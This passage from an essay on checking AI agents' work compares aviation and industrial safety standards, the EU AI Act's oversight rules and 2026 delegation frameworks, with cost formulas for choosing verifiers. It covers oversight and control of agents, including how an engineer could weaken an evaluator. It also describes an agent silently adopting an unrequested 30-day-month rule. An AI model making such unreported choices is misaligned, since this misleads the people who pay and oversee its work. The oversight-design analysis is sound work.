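LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another company that sells testing tools, summarizes the official explanation of the rule. The rule is meant to stop a single misreading from entering both the software and the check. The verifier can work for the same company and the same manager. When tests of the detailed requirements must be independent, the programmer who wrote the code can't write them, but may write tests of the broader requirements, because several people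 usually develop those together.

In the billing case, where the same misreading affected both the code and its test, requiring more thorough tests might not have helped. Level C requires tests that run every statement in the code, and level B adds tests that take each decision every possible way. But the agent's formula divides by 30 and contains no decision about the month, so one test for April could satisfy both requirements for that formula. A different person, starting from the rule that customers pay for the days they used, would have been more likely to test July, which has 31 days.

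### When a tool does the checking

According to LDRA, a tool can provide the independence if its check is equivalent to a person's. The tool may then need qualification, a separate process to show that people can rely on it for a particular use. Qualification has five levels, level 1 being the strictest. The level depends on how much harm the aircraft software could cause and on what the tool does.

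| What the tool does | For level A software | For level D software |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Checks the software, and its result justifies dropping other checks or development steps | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Could miss an error, but its result does not justify dropping anything else | Level 5 | Level 5 |

If a company applied this scheme to agents, an agent that writes code would belong in the first row. An evaluator would belong in the second row if its approval let the company skip human review, and in the third if people still did the same reviews. The company would therefore need stronger evidence that the evaluator was reliable once it used the evaluator's approval to skip other work.

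Even level 5 is hard to meet with a language model. Holloway and Graydon explain that users have to define what the tool must do, install it correctly, verify that its output meets those requirements and control which release they use. Verification is harder if the evaluator's verdict varies from run to run, and it may no longer be valid after the supplier updates the model.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group, interprets DO-330/ED-215 to mean that, at the two strictest levels, the people who write the cases for verifying a tool in use should not have developed the tool. Its paper, *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), has no official force. The same precaution would make sense for AI evaluators. The Universal Verifier for web tasks, for example, did better on the labels its developers had used to refine it than on outside labels.

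### Independent people, departments and organizations

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as a controller that opens a relief valve before a tank bursts. Each protective function has a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a function that equipment rarely calls on, the level follows from how often the function may fail when needed:

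allowed chance of failure = tolerable accidents per year / dangerous situations per year

Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every two years, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 1,000 years. The controller's allowed chance of failing when needed is 0.001/0.5, or 1 in 500. SIL 2 covers chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so the controller needs SIL 2. Each higher level is ten times stricter, and SIL 4 covers chances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

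The standard also requires a functional safety assessment, in which assessors examine the evidence and judge whether the system is safe enough. They recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. In the 2010 edition, the assessors' minimum independence depends on the possible consequence of a failure.

| Possible consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
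| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | Independent department or organization |
| Very many deaths | Independent organization |

For the design and construction of the protective system, including its software, the same steps apply to SIL 1 through SIL 4. Where the table gives two options, the more independent one is more appropriate if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the system is complex or new. All of these conditions would often hold for an agent.

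An independent person takes no part in the work being assessed and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent organization has separate management and resources, although it can belong to the same parent company. This separation seems to address a problem that using a different person does not solve, since a colleague may understand the system differently from its designer but still answer to the manager whose project is late.

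The table governs only the safety assessment. Engineers can test their own SIL 4 controller, and an independent organization then judges whether those tests and the other evidence are adequate. DO-178C instead applies independence to individual objectives, including some of the tests. In the billing case, an IEC-style rule would let the agent run tests, but someone outside the project would have to decide whether a 30-day test was enough.

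### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's credit, with exceptions for some narrow tasks. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. An agent that corrects a subscription bill would probably fall outside this class, but one that decides which customers get credit could fall inside it.

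These requirements have not yet taken effect. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 will require providers (the companies that develop these systems or have them developed) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

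The article also requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on its output. Being aware of the tendency doesn't ensure that they resist it, and a warning would do little for a reviewer who has only minutes to read a large code change. A more practical part of the Act requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

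Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what an overseer must be able to do. It does not expressly require anyone to approve each result before the organization uses it. Suppose a recruiting agent ranks 500 applicants, and a manager can reverse any ranking but examines only the top ten. The manager will miss a good applicant whom the agent wrongly ranked 300th. Whether this oversight is enough would depend on the risks and the other safeguards.

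The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The organization may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can make an exception for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

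This rule comes closest to specifying who must accept an AI system's result. "Separately" matters because a second person who has seen the first agree adds little. But both people still know the system has proposed a match, so they may share a bias toward confirming it. Asking each to pick the person from several similar faces, without marking the system's choice, would be a harder test.

### Whether another model counts as independent

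DO-178C and IEC 61508 require a more independent checker as the possible harm grows. The AI Act requires capable human overseers for the uses it lists and for regulated products. None of the three defines when one AI model is independent of another.

Having a fresh session of the same model check the code would not serve the purpose of the rule for aircraft software, because two sessions of one model often make the same errors. It would meet the rule's wording, though, because the checking session did not write the code. Even with a model from another family, the company would have to measure how often the two models miss the same errors, which neither safety standard requires for human checkers.

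Human independence also depends on separate interests, which matters for an AI evaluator because the people who configure it have careers to protect. If an engineer's bonus depends on finishing a project by Friday and the evaluator keeps rejecting the agent's work, the engineer could loosen the rubric, allow more attempts or choose a more lenient model. Using a model from a different supplier would not prevent this if the same engineer could change the settings. An independent department, as described in IEC 61508, would prevent it if that department controlled the evaluator's instructions and saw its rejections.

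### Requirements that somebody else has written

Both safety standards assume that people have specified what the system should do before anyone judges whether it does it. Holloway and Graydon find that DO-178C depends heavily on this. Its objectives establish that the software correctly meets its requirements, so if those requirements leave out something needed for safety, developers can follow the standard carefully and still build unsafe software.

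Holloway wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. The software had responded to a false reading from a single sensor, largely as Boeing had specified, so the code could have passed an independent check against that specification.

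According to Holloway and Graydon, DO-178C alone would not be enough in a field where software developers usually write their own requirements. Agents often write their own requirements too. In Anthropic's system for building applications, for example, no person approved the requirements that the builder and the evaluator both used.

In aviation, DO-178C requires developers to send any requirement that arises during development, called a derived requirement, to the people responsible for system safety, who consider whether it creates a new danger. The billing agent's decision to treat every month as 30 days was similar, because nobody had asked for it and it changed what customers paid. If the agent had reported it as a new requirement, the head of billing could have rejected it without reading any code.

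This practice should transfer well to agents, because listing assumptions takes them little time. But it works only for assumptions the agent recognizes. An agent that has never considered how long a month is won't list an assumption about it, so someone still has to test the result.

### Work that finishes in minutes

A long assessment is easier to justify when a company can use its result many times. If independent engineers spend 40 hours assessing software that then runs unchanged on 10,000 flights, they spend about 14 seconds per flight. An agent, however, may finish 50 different tasks in a day, each from a one-sentence request, and nobody can give every result a 40-hour assessment.

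A company could instead assess the agent once for a particular kind of task. But that assessment would be weaker evidence about the agent's next result than approval of aircraft software is about the next flight, because the agent writes something new each time while the aircraft runs the same code. Holloway and Graydon think the US regulator may be wise to approve software only for specific products, because whether the evidence is adequate depends on the details of a project.

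The initial classification could also be wrong. DO-178C relies on a separate safety assessment to assign the right level. Developers are more likely to miss a critical error if that assessment puts dangerous software at level D. Putting harmless software at level A wastes effort. An agent that classified its own task could misread it in the same way when classifying it and when doing it. The billing agent might classify its task as a small arithmetic repair, even though the result will charge several thousand cards.

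The exact steps in the safety standards reflect expert judgment, so they aren't a formula to copy either. When the committee behind DO-178C tried to explain its objectives, members generally agreed that nearly all were necessary but disagreed about why. According to Holloway and Graydon, they disagreed even more about which levels each objective should apply to. No experiment shows that the increase from 18 independent objectives to 30 catches a particular share of errors.

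Such experiments would be difficult in aviation because the most serious failures are so rare. Rapita Systems lists a maximum rate of one in a billion for catastrophic failures, which aviation engineers count per flight hour. Testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that a system meets this rate. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on how people built and checked the software.

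Agents make ordinary mistakes often enough that a company can collect 200 wrong results within weeks and count how many an evaluator catches. That count is better evidence of how well the evaluator works than its formal independence is. Rare, deadly errors are still hard to measure. Even if an agent completes 300 tasks without a fatal mistake, its true rate of fatal mistakes could be as high as about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without one, and each change of model could require new tests.

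## Rules for matching the verifier to the task

Aircraft software standards specify how independent a checker has to be. No equivalent standard exists for an agent that finishes many different tasks a day, but in 2026 several authors proposed rules for deciding who should check each one. Most of the rules depend on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. They differ on when the check takes place and whether a person has to see every result.

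### Dividing work until someone can check it

The most detailed proposal is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It starts from the properties of the task. Besides harm, reversibility, verifiability and subjectivity, these include uncertainty about the outcome, duration, cost and how much sensitive background information the task requires. Short, low-stakes tasks with a predictable outcome can skip the delegation procedure, because arranging and checking the handover could take more effort than the task is worth.

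For everything else, they propose "contract-first decomposition", in which whoever assigns a task may hand it over only if the outcome can be verified precisely. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the assigner divides the task into smaller ones until each can be checked with an available method, such as a set of tests or a formal proof.

The head of billing's request to fix the double charge could be split into code that counts the days a customer had each version of the subscription and code that calculates the total from those days and the prices. A program can check the day count against a calendar for every date in the next ten years, which would have caught the agent's 30-day month immediately.

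Pieces of code that each pass their own tests can still produce a wrong result together. For example, if the code for the old version and the code for the new version both charge for the day of the switch, the customer pays for 32 days in July. Someone therefore also has to test a complete bill.

Dividing a task doesn't remove the need for taste or expertise. The shape, colors and lettering of a logo are each as subjective as the whole. Reid and colleagues point out that checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner, and 20 sound clauses can still make a bad contract. For highly subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues fall back on a person who specifies what is wanted and gives feedback over several rounds.

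### Checking before or after the effects

Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify a result. In the simplest, whoever assigned the task inspects the result directly, if they can access and understand it. Otherwise, they can hire a third party, such as an auditing agent, a certified expert or a panel.

Another method is a cryptographic proof, which shows that a particular program ran correctly on particular data without revealing the data. A hospital could use one to show that it ran an agreed analysis on patient records it can't share. But the proof doesn't show that the program was the right one. The billing agent could supply a valid proof that its code turned a July upgrade into a bill for $47.00, even if that amount was wrong.

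Finally, several agents can judge the result, and those that side with the majority are rewarded. Tomašev and colleagues think this might make verification by language models more robust. The experiments on shared errors are a reason to doubt this, because the reward encourages each agent to predict the others' answers. If most of them assume a 30-day month, an agent that counts 31 days in July gets no reward.

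Any of these checks can be done before the result takes effect, with the work on hold until it passes. The alternative is to assume that the work succeeded unless someone challenges it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version in which the executing agent's side deposits money before starting. Whoever assigned the task can dispute the result within a set period by depositing a matching sum. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the executing agent's side may lose its deposit.

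A dispute period avoids checking work that nobody doubts, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest it especially for subjective work that is hard to verify. But it only works if someone notices the error before the period ends. If the company released the billing repair on April 1 with a 30-day dispute period, the April bills would be correct, and the period would end before the first wrong bill went out in May.

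It also requires that money can make up for the harm, which it can't do when an agent leaks a private medical record. Even when money would be enough, the deposit may be too small. Suppose an agent with a $500 deposit pays a supplier's $40,000 invoice into a fraudster's account. The company wins its dispute three days later and receives the $500, but the fraudster has already emptied the account. A $40,000 deposit would cover the loss, but few people would lock up that much to run an agent that earns $2 per payment.

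Irreversible tasks therefore need a check before they take effect. Under the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, agents must get explicit confirmation before irreversible actions. If a reversible part of a job fails, the system may automatically give it to another agent, but if an irreversible and critical part fails, the system must stop or call a person. The proposal also calls for mandatory checks on some kinds of work, such as financial transactions, because agents that compete on price would otherwise have a reason to drop them.

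### Tiers, checkpoints and a formula

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a framework for teams in which people and AI share the work. The team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easy it is to verify, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done on that type of task. The team then uses a table to convert the ratings into one of four tiers.

| Tier | What the AI does | Who checks the result |
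|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Helps a person do the work | The person, while working |
| 2. Supervised | Produces the result | A person reviews every result before delivery |
| 3. Monitored | Produces the result | Automated checks, and a person reviews a sample afterwards, 20% at first |
| 4. Bounded | Works alone within set limits | Monitoring of the limits, with periodic audits |

Only well-defined, easily verified tasks with minor consequences can reach Tier 4, and only if the AI has a mature record on them. If an error would be serious, even an AI with a mature record stays at Tier 2, and the team does not give the task to an unproven one. Every result has a named human owner at every tier.

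A task takes longer to move up a tier than to move down one. Moving from Tier 3 to Tier 4, for example, takes at least eight work cycles without a critical error. A single critical error moves the task down at once, and anyone on the team can trigger the demotion without approval.

Bara sensibly uses the AI's record on the same type of task, since general ability can be a poor guide to a particular job. But a short record doesn't prove much. If one cycle in ten contains a critical error, the AI still has a 43% chance of completing eight cycles without one (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

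A 20% sample also leaves four out of five wrong results unexamined. In a hypothetical example from Bara, a faulty software test gets past a 15% sample, and the team finds it only when combining the parts of the program. Sampling mainly measures how often the AI is wrong, so Tier 3 suits work where one bad result does little damage.

An international group of AI safety experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 set out a broader principle for human oversight. People should make decisions at defined points in an agent's work, with the amount of oversight depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They can approve an action beforehand, monitor the agent as it works or review results in batches, and another AI system can help. As the agent proves reliable, the organization can require fewer approvals. The principle doesn't set thresholds, so two companies could both follow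 it and check the same payment very differently.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a more precise rule:

send the case to a person if the chance of success is below a threshold, **or** the action is irreversible, **or** the cost exceeds the agent's budget

*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need to contact people, has almost the same conditions, except that the third replaces the budget with whether the agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed steps. The agent also has to tell the person why it stopped, what has happened and what it needs.

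A program can apply either rule instantly, and because any one condition is enough, an agent's confidence doesn't exempt an irreversible action. But many harmless actions are irreversible. An agent that sends 200 routine emails a day would need 200 approvals, and the person would soon stop reading the requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that confirming every action can cancel the benefit of delegating.

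Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest considering both how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. Software would block the most dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and send the rest to a person. They propose this for permissions, but a company could sort finished results in the same way.

The confidence condition is harder to fix. The billing agent's repair passed its test, and the agent would probably have given it a high chance of success. Confidence also falls quickly when several judgments must all be right. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) describes voice assistants that must determine whether someone is addressing them, who is speaking and what the person said. An assistant that is 95% sure of each has about an 86% chance of being right about all three (0.95³). If it reported only its confidence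 in the words, it would seem more reliable than it is. A measured success rate on similar tasks, as in Bara's framework, is a safer basis for the threshold than the agent's own estimate.

### What a check is worth

The right threshold depends on what an error costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives it from two amounts:

threshold = 1 − cost of the person's time / cost of an error

If a person's time costs $60 and an error costs $1,000, the agent should act alone only when it has at least a 94% chance of being right. If an error costs $100, a 40% chance is enough. These thresholds assume that the agent's confidence is accurate and, in effect, that the person never makes a costly mistake.

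People do make mistakes, and an evaluator may be a cheaper option. A fuller comparison gives each verifier an expected cost, meaning its average cost over many tasks:

expected cost = price of the check + (chance that the work is wrong × miss rate × loss) + cost of false rejections

The miss rate is the share of wrong results that the verifier passes, and the loss is the damage one of those results does. Suppose 20% of an agent's results are wrong. The agent's own check misses 39% of them, about the average for the terminal agents. An evaluator misses 20% and costs $2 more, while a person misses 10% and costs $58 more than the evaluator. Apart from the 39%, these values are invented. If L is the loss, and false rejections are left out for now, the costs above that of the agent's own check are:

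agent's own check = 0.20 × 0.39 × L = 0.078L

evaluator = 2 + 0.20 × 0.20 × L = 2 + 0.04L

person = 60 + 0.20 × 0.10 × L = 60 + 0.02L

The evaluator costs $2 more than the agent's own check and saves 0.038L, where L is the loss, so it is worth using when L is above $2/0.038, or about $53. Replacing the evaluator with a person costs another $58 and saves another 0.02L, which is worthwhile when L is above $58/0.02, or $2,900.

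Those thresholds assume that the person stays alert. If she has too much to review and misses 18%, she saves only 0.004L compared with the evaluator, and the threshold rises to $14,500. If she misses 20% or more, her review isn't worth the extra cost, however large the loss.

| Loss from a wrong result | Agent's own check | Evaluator | Person who misses 10% | Person who misses 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
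| $20 | $1.56 | $2.80 | $60.40 | $60.72 |
| $500 | $39 | $22 | $70 | $78 |
| $10,000 | $780 | $402 | $260 | $420 |

As with the music program, a better model makes checks harder to justify. If 2% of results are wrong instead of 20%, the thresholds rise to about $526 and $29,000.

False rejections also raise the break-even loss. Suppose the evaluator rejects 10% more of the correct results than the agent's own check does, and each false rejection wastes $40 of a programmer's time. Since 80% of the results are correct, this adds 0.80 × 0.10 × $40, or $3.20 per task. The evaluator now has to save $5.20 instead of $2, so it pays for itself only when the loss is above about $137.

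A company can also use both an evaluator and a person. If the two miss errors independently, together they miss only 2% of errors, and adding the person's $60 review to the evaluator is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than about $1,670. If the evaluator also misses every error the person misses, the threshold is $3,000.

The loss is usually the hardest value to estimate. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* points out that people can often describe a loss only in words, such as "hard to undo". But comparing verifiers doesn't require an exact figure. The head of billing may not know whether a faulty letter would cost $200 or $800 in complaints, but the evaluator is the cheapest verifier at either amount.

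### Losses too large to average

The average loss can be a poor basis for choosing a verifier when one loss would be ruinous. Suppose a mistake would cost a company $5 million and force it to close, and the chance that one gets past the evaluator is 1 in 100,000 per task. The average loss is $50 per task, so by that measure a person who caught every mistake would not be worth paying an extra $58 per task. But if the agent does 20,000 of these tasks a year and the company relies on the evaluator, it has an 18% chance of closing within the year.

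The calculation goes wrong because it counts one loss of $5 million as equal to 100,000 losses of $50. The company could pay for the small losses over time, but it can't recover from losing $5 million at once. The probability is also likely to be a guess, because errors this rare are hard to measure. If the error could kill someone, that person may have had no say in the trade-off.

A fixed rule is better here. For example, a person might have to check every task that could cause such a loss, whatever the average is. Bara's framework has this kind of rule for serious errors, as do the safety standards that require more independence where more people could die.

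People miss errors too, so the rule should also limit the damage an error can do. If the person caught half the mistakes that got past the evaluator, the company would still have about a 10% chance of closing within the year. Huang and Zhou describe layers of restrictions around an agent, including spending caps. If the bank capped the agent's payments at $50,000 each and $100,000 a day, a single mistake could no longer close the company.

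### Four tasks

The rules lead to different checks for tidying a private spreadsheet, patching a well-tested service, paying suppliers and designing a logo.

| Task | Harm if it is wrong | Fact or taste | Checks, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a private spreadsheet | A few minutes of work, if the owner kept a copy | Mostly fact | The agent compares totals with the original |
| Patching a well-tested service | A short fault before the old version returns | Fact | Existing tests, an evaluator, then monitoring after release |
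| Paying suppliers | Money that the company may never recover | Fact | A program that matches records, then a person, before payment |
| Designing a logo | A wasted draft, until the company prints it | Mostly taste | A program for technical faults, then the person who asked for it |

For the spreadsheet, the agent's own check is enough if the owner keeps a copy. At a loss of $20, it is the cheapest option in the calculation. The agent can compare the number of rows and the column totals before and after, which is a good check because the expected answers come from the original file. Under Bara's framework, an unproven agent would start at Tier 1, with a person doing the work, which is too cautious here. The exemption that Tomašev and colleagues make for short, low-stakes tasks fits better.

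The company's programmers have already written tests for the service. An evaluator in a fresh context reads the patch after it passes them. The company then releases the patch to 1% of users, and software automatically restores the old version within minutes if errors increase. Assuming success works well here because monitoring detects faults quickly and the company can undo the release. If a fault would cost $500, the evaluator is also the cheapest verifier in the table above. Under Bara's framework, a person would still review every patch until the AI had a mature record.

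The part of the billing repair that charges customers' cards should follow the rule for payments instead, because the company can't easily undo the charges.

Nearly every rule would require a person to approve an agent's payment to a supplier, because the company may not get the money back. A program should first match each invoice with the order, the delivery record and the account the company paid last time, because it can compare 200 account numbers more reliably than a person can. The person can then concentrate on new suppliers, changed bank details and unusual amounts. If an account number has changed, the person should phone the supplier on a number already on file, because the agent may have taken the new details from a forged invoice.

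She doesn't have to review every small payment. If a review cost $60, for example, reviewing a regular $40 bill would cost more than the bill. The company could automatically pay bills below a set amount if they match earlier ones, as long as it limits the daily total.

Roitman's formula leaves out subjectivity, as the logo example shows. An agent may be confident in its design, anyone can delete the file, and the job may cost $5, so none of the three conditions calls for a person. The expected-cost calculation could give the same answer if a bad draft wastes only $20. Yet only the person who asked for the logo can say whether she likes it. Her miss rate has no clear meaning here, since her preference is the standard. Bara's framework handles this correctly by keeping subjective tasks at Tier 1, and Tomašev and colleagues do so by listing subjectivity as a separate property.

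Risk and subjectivity therefore call for different verifiers. High-risk work needs independent evidence and someone with the authority to stop it. That person's taste doesn't affect whether an account number is correct. The person whose preference counts should judge subjective work, even if she is careless about facts and little is at stake.

Some work needs both automated and human checks. If a company plans to print a new logo on 100,000 boxes, a program should first check that each design's file opens and its lettering is readable at small sizes. A lawyer should then check a shortlist for similar trademarks before the owner chooses, so that she doesn't settle on a design the company can't use. Someone should compare a printed sample with her choice before the full print run.

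### Rules with little field testing

Hardly anyone has tested these rules in real work, which is the main objection to all of them. Tomašev and colleagues argue mostly from research on human organizations, such as how many workers one manager can supervise. That research gives good reasons for limiting how many agents one person oversees, but it doesn't show that their system of deposits and proofs would catch errors.

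Bara says that empirical validation is future work and calls the recommended thresholds reasoned estimates. Bara demonstrates the framework with an invented six-person team, and even that team doesn't apply the table consistently. It puts a user documentation update in Tier 2, rating verifiability and consequences as medium and the AI's record as "emerging". With those ratings, the table gives Tier 1 if the task is moderately well defined and has no matching row if it is very well defined.

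The Singapore group drew on what AI developers and cloud companies already do, which is evidence that its principle is practical but not that it reduces wrong results. Huang and Zhou apply their patterns to four fields, including lending and healthcare, to show that the patterns can describe such systems. This does not measure what the checks catch. The proof in *Act or Escalate?* applies only as far as its assumptions hold. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes handing a case to a person as a pattern, not a settled protocol, and calls for evaluating human involvement as a form of control that can fail.

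The expected-cost calculation has the same weakness, since most of its values are invented. A company can replace them with its own, and it could test the rules on past work. For the test, it could select several hundred finished tasks whose results people have since checked carefully, and have two employees rate each task separately, using only the original request. If their ratings often differ, the rules depend too much on who applies them.

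The company would then work out which verifier each task would have had under each rule, how many wrong results would probably have passed and what the checks would have cost. The comparison should include a simple rule, such as having a person review anything that could lose more than $3,000 or that depends on taste. If the four-tier framework doesn't do better than that rule, the company can skip rating every task.
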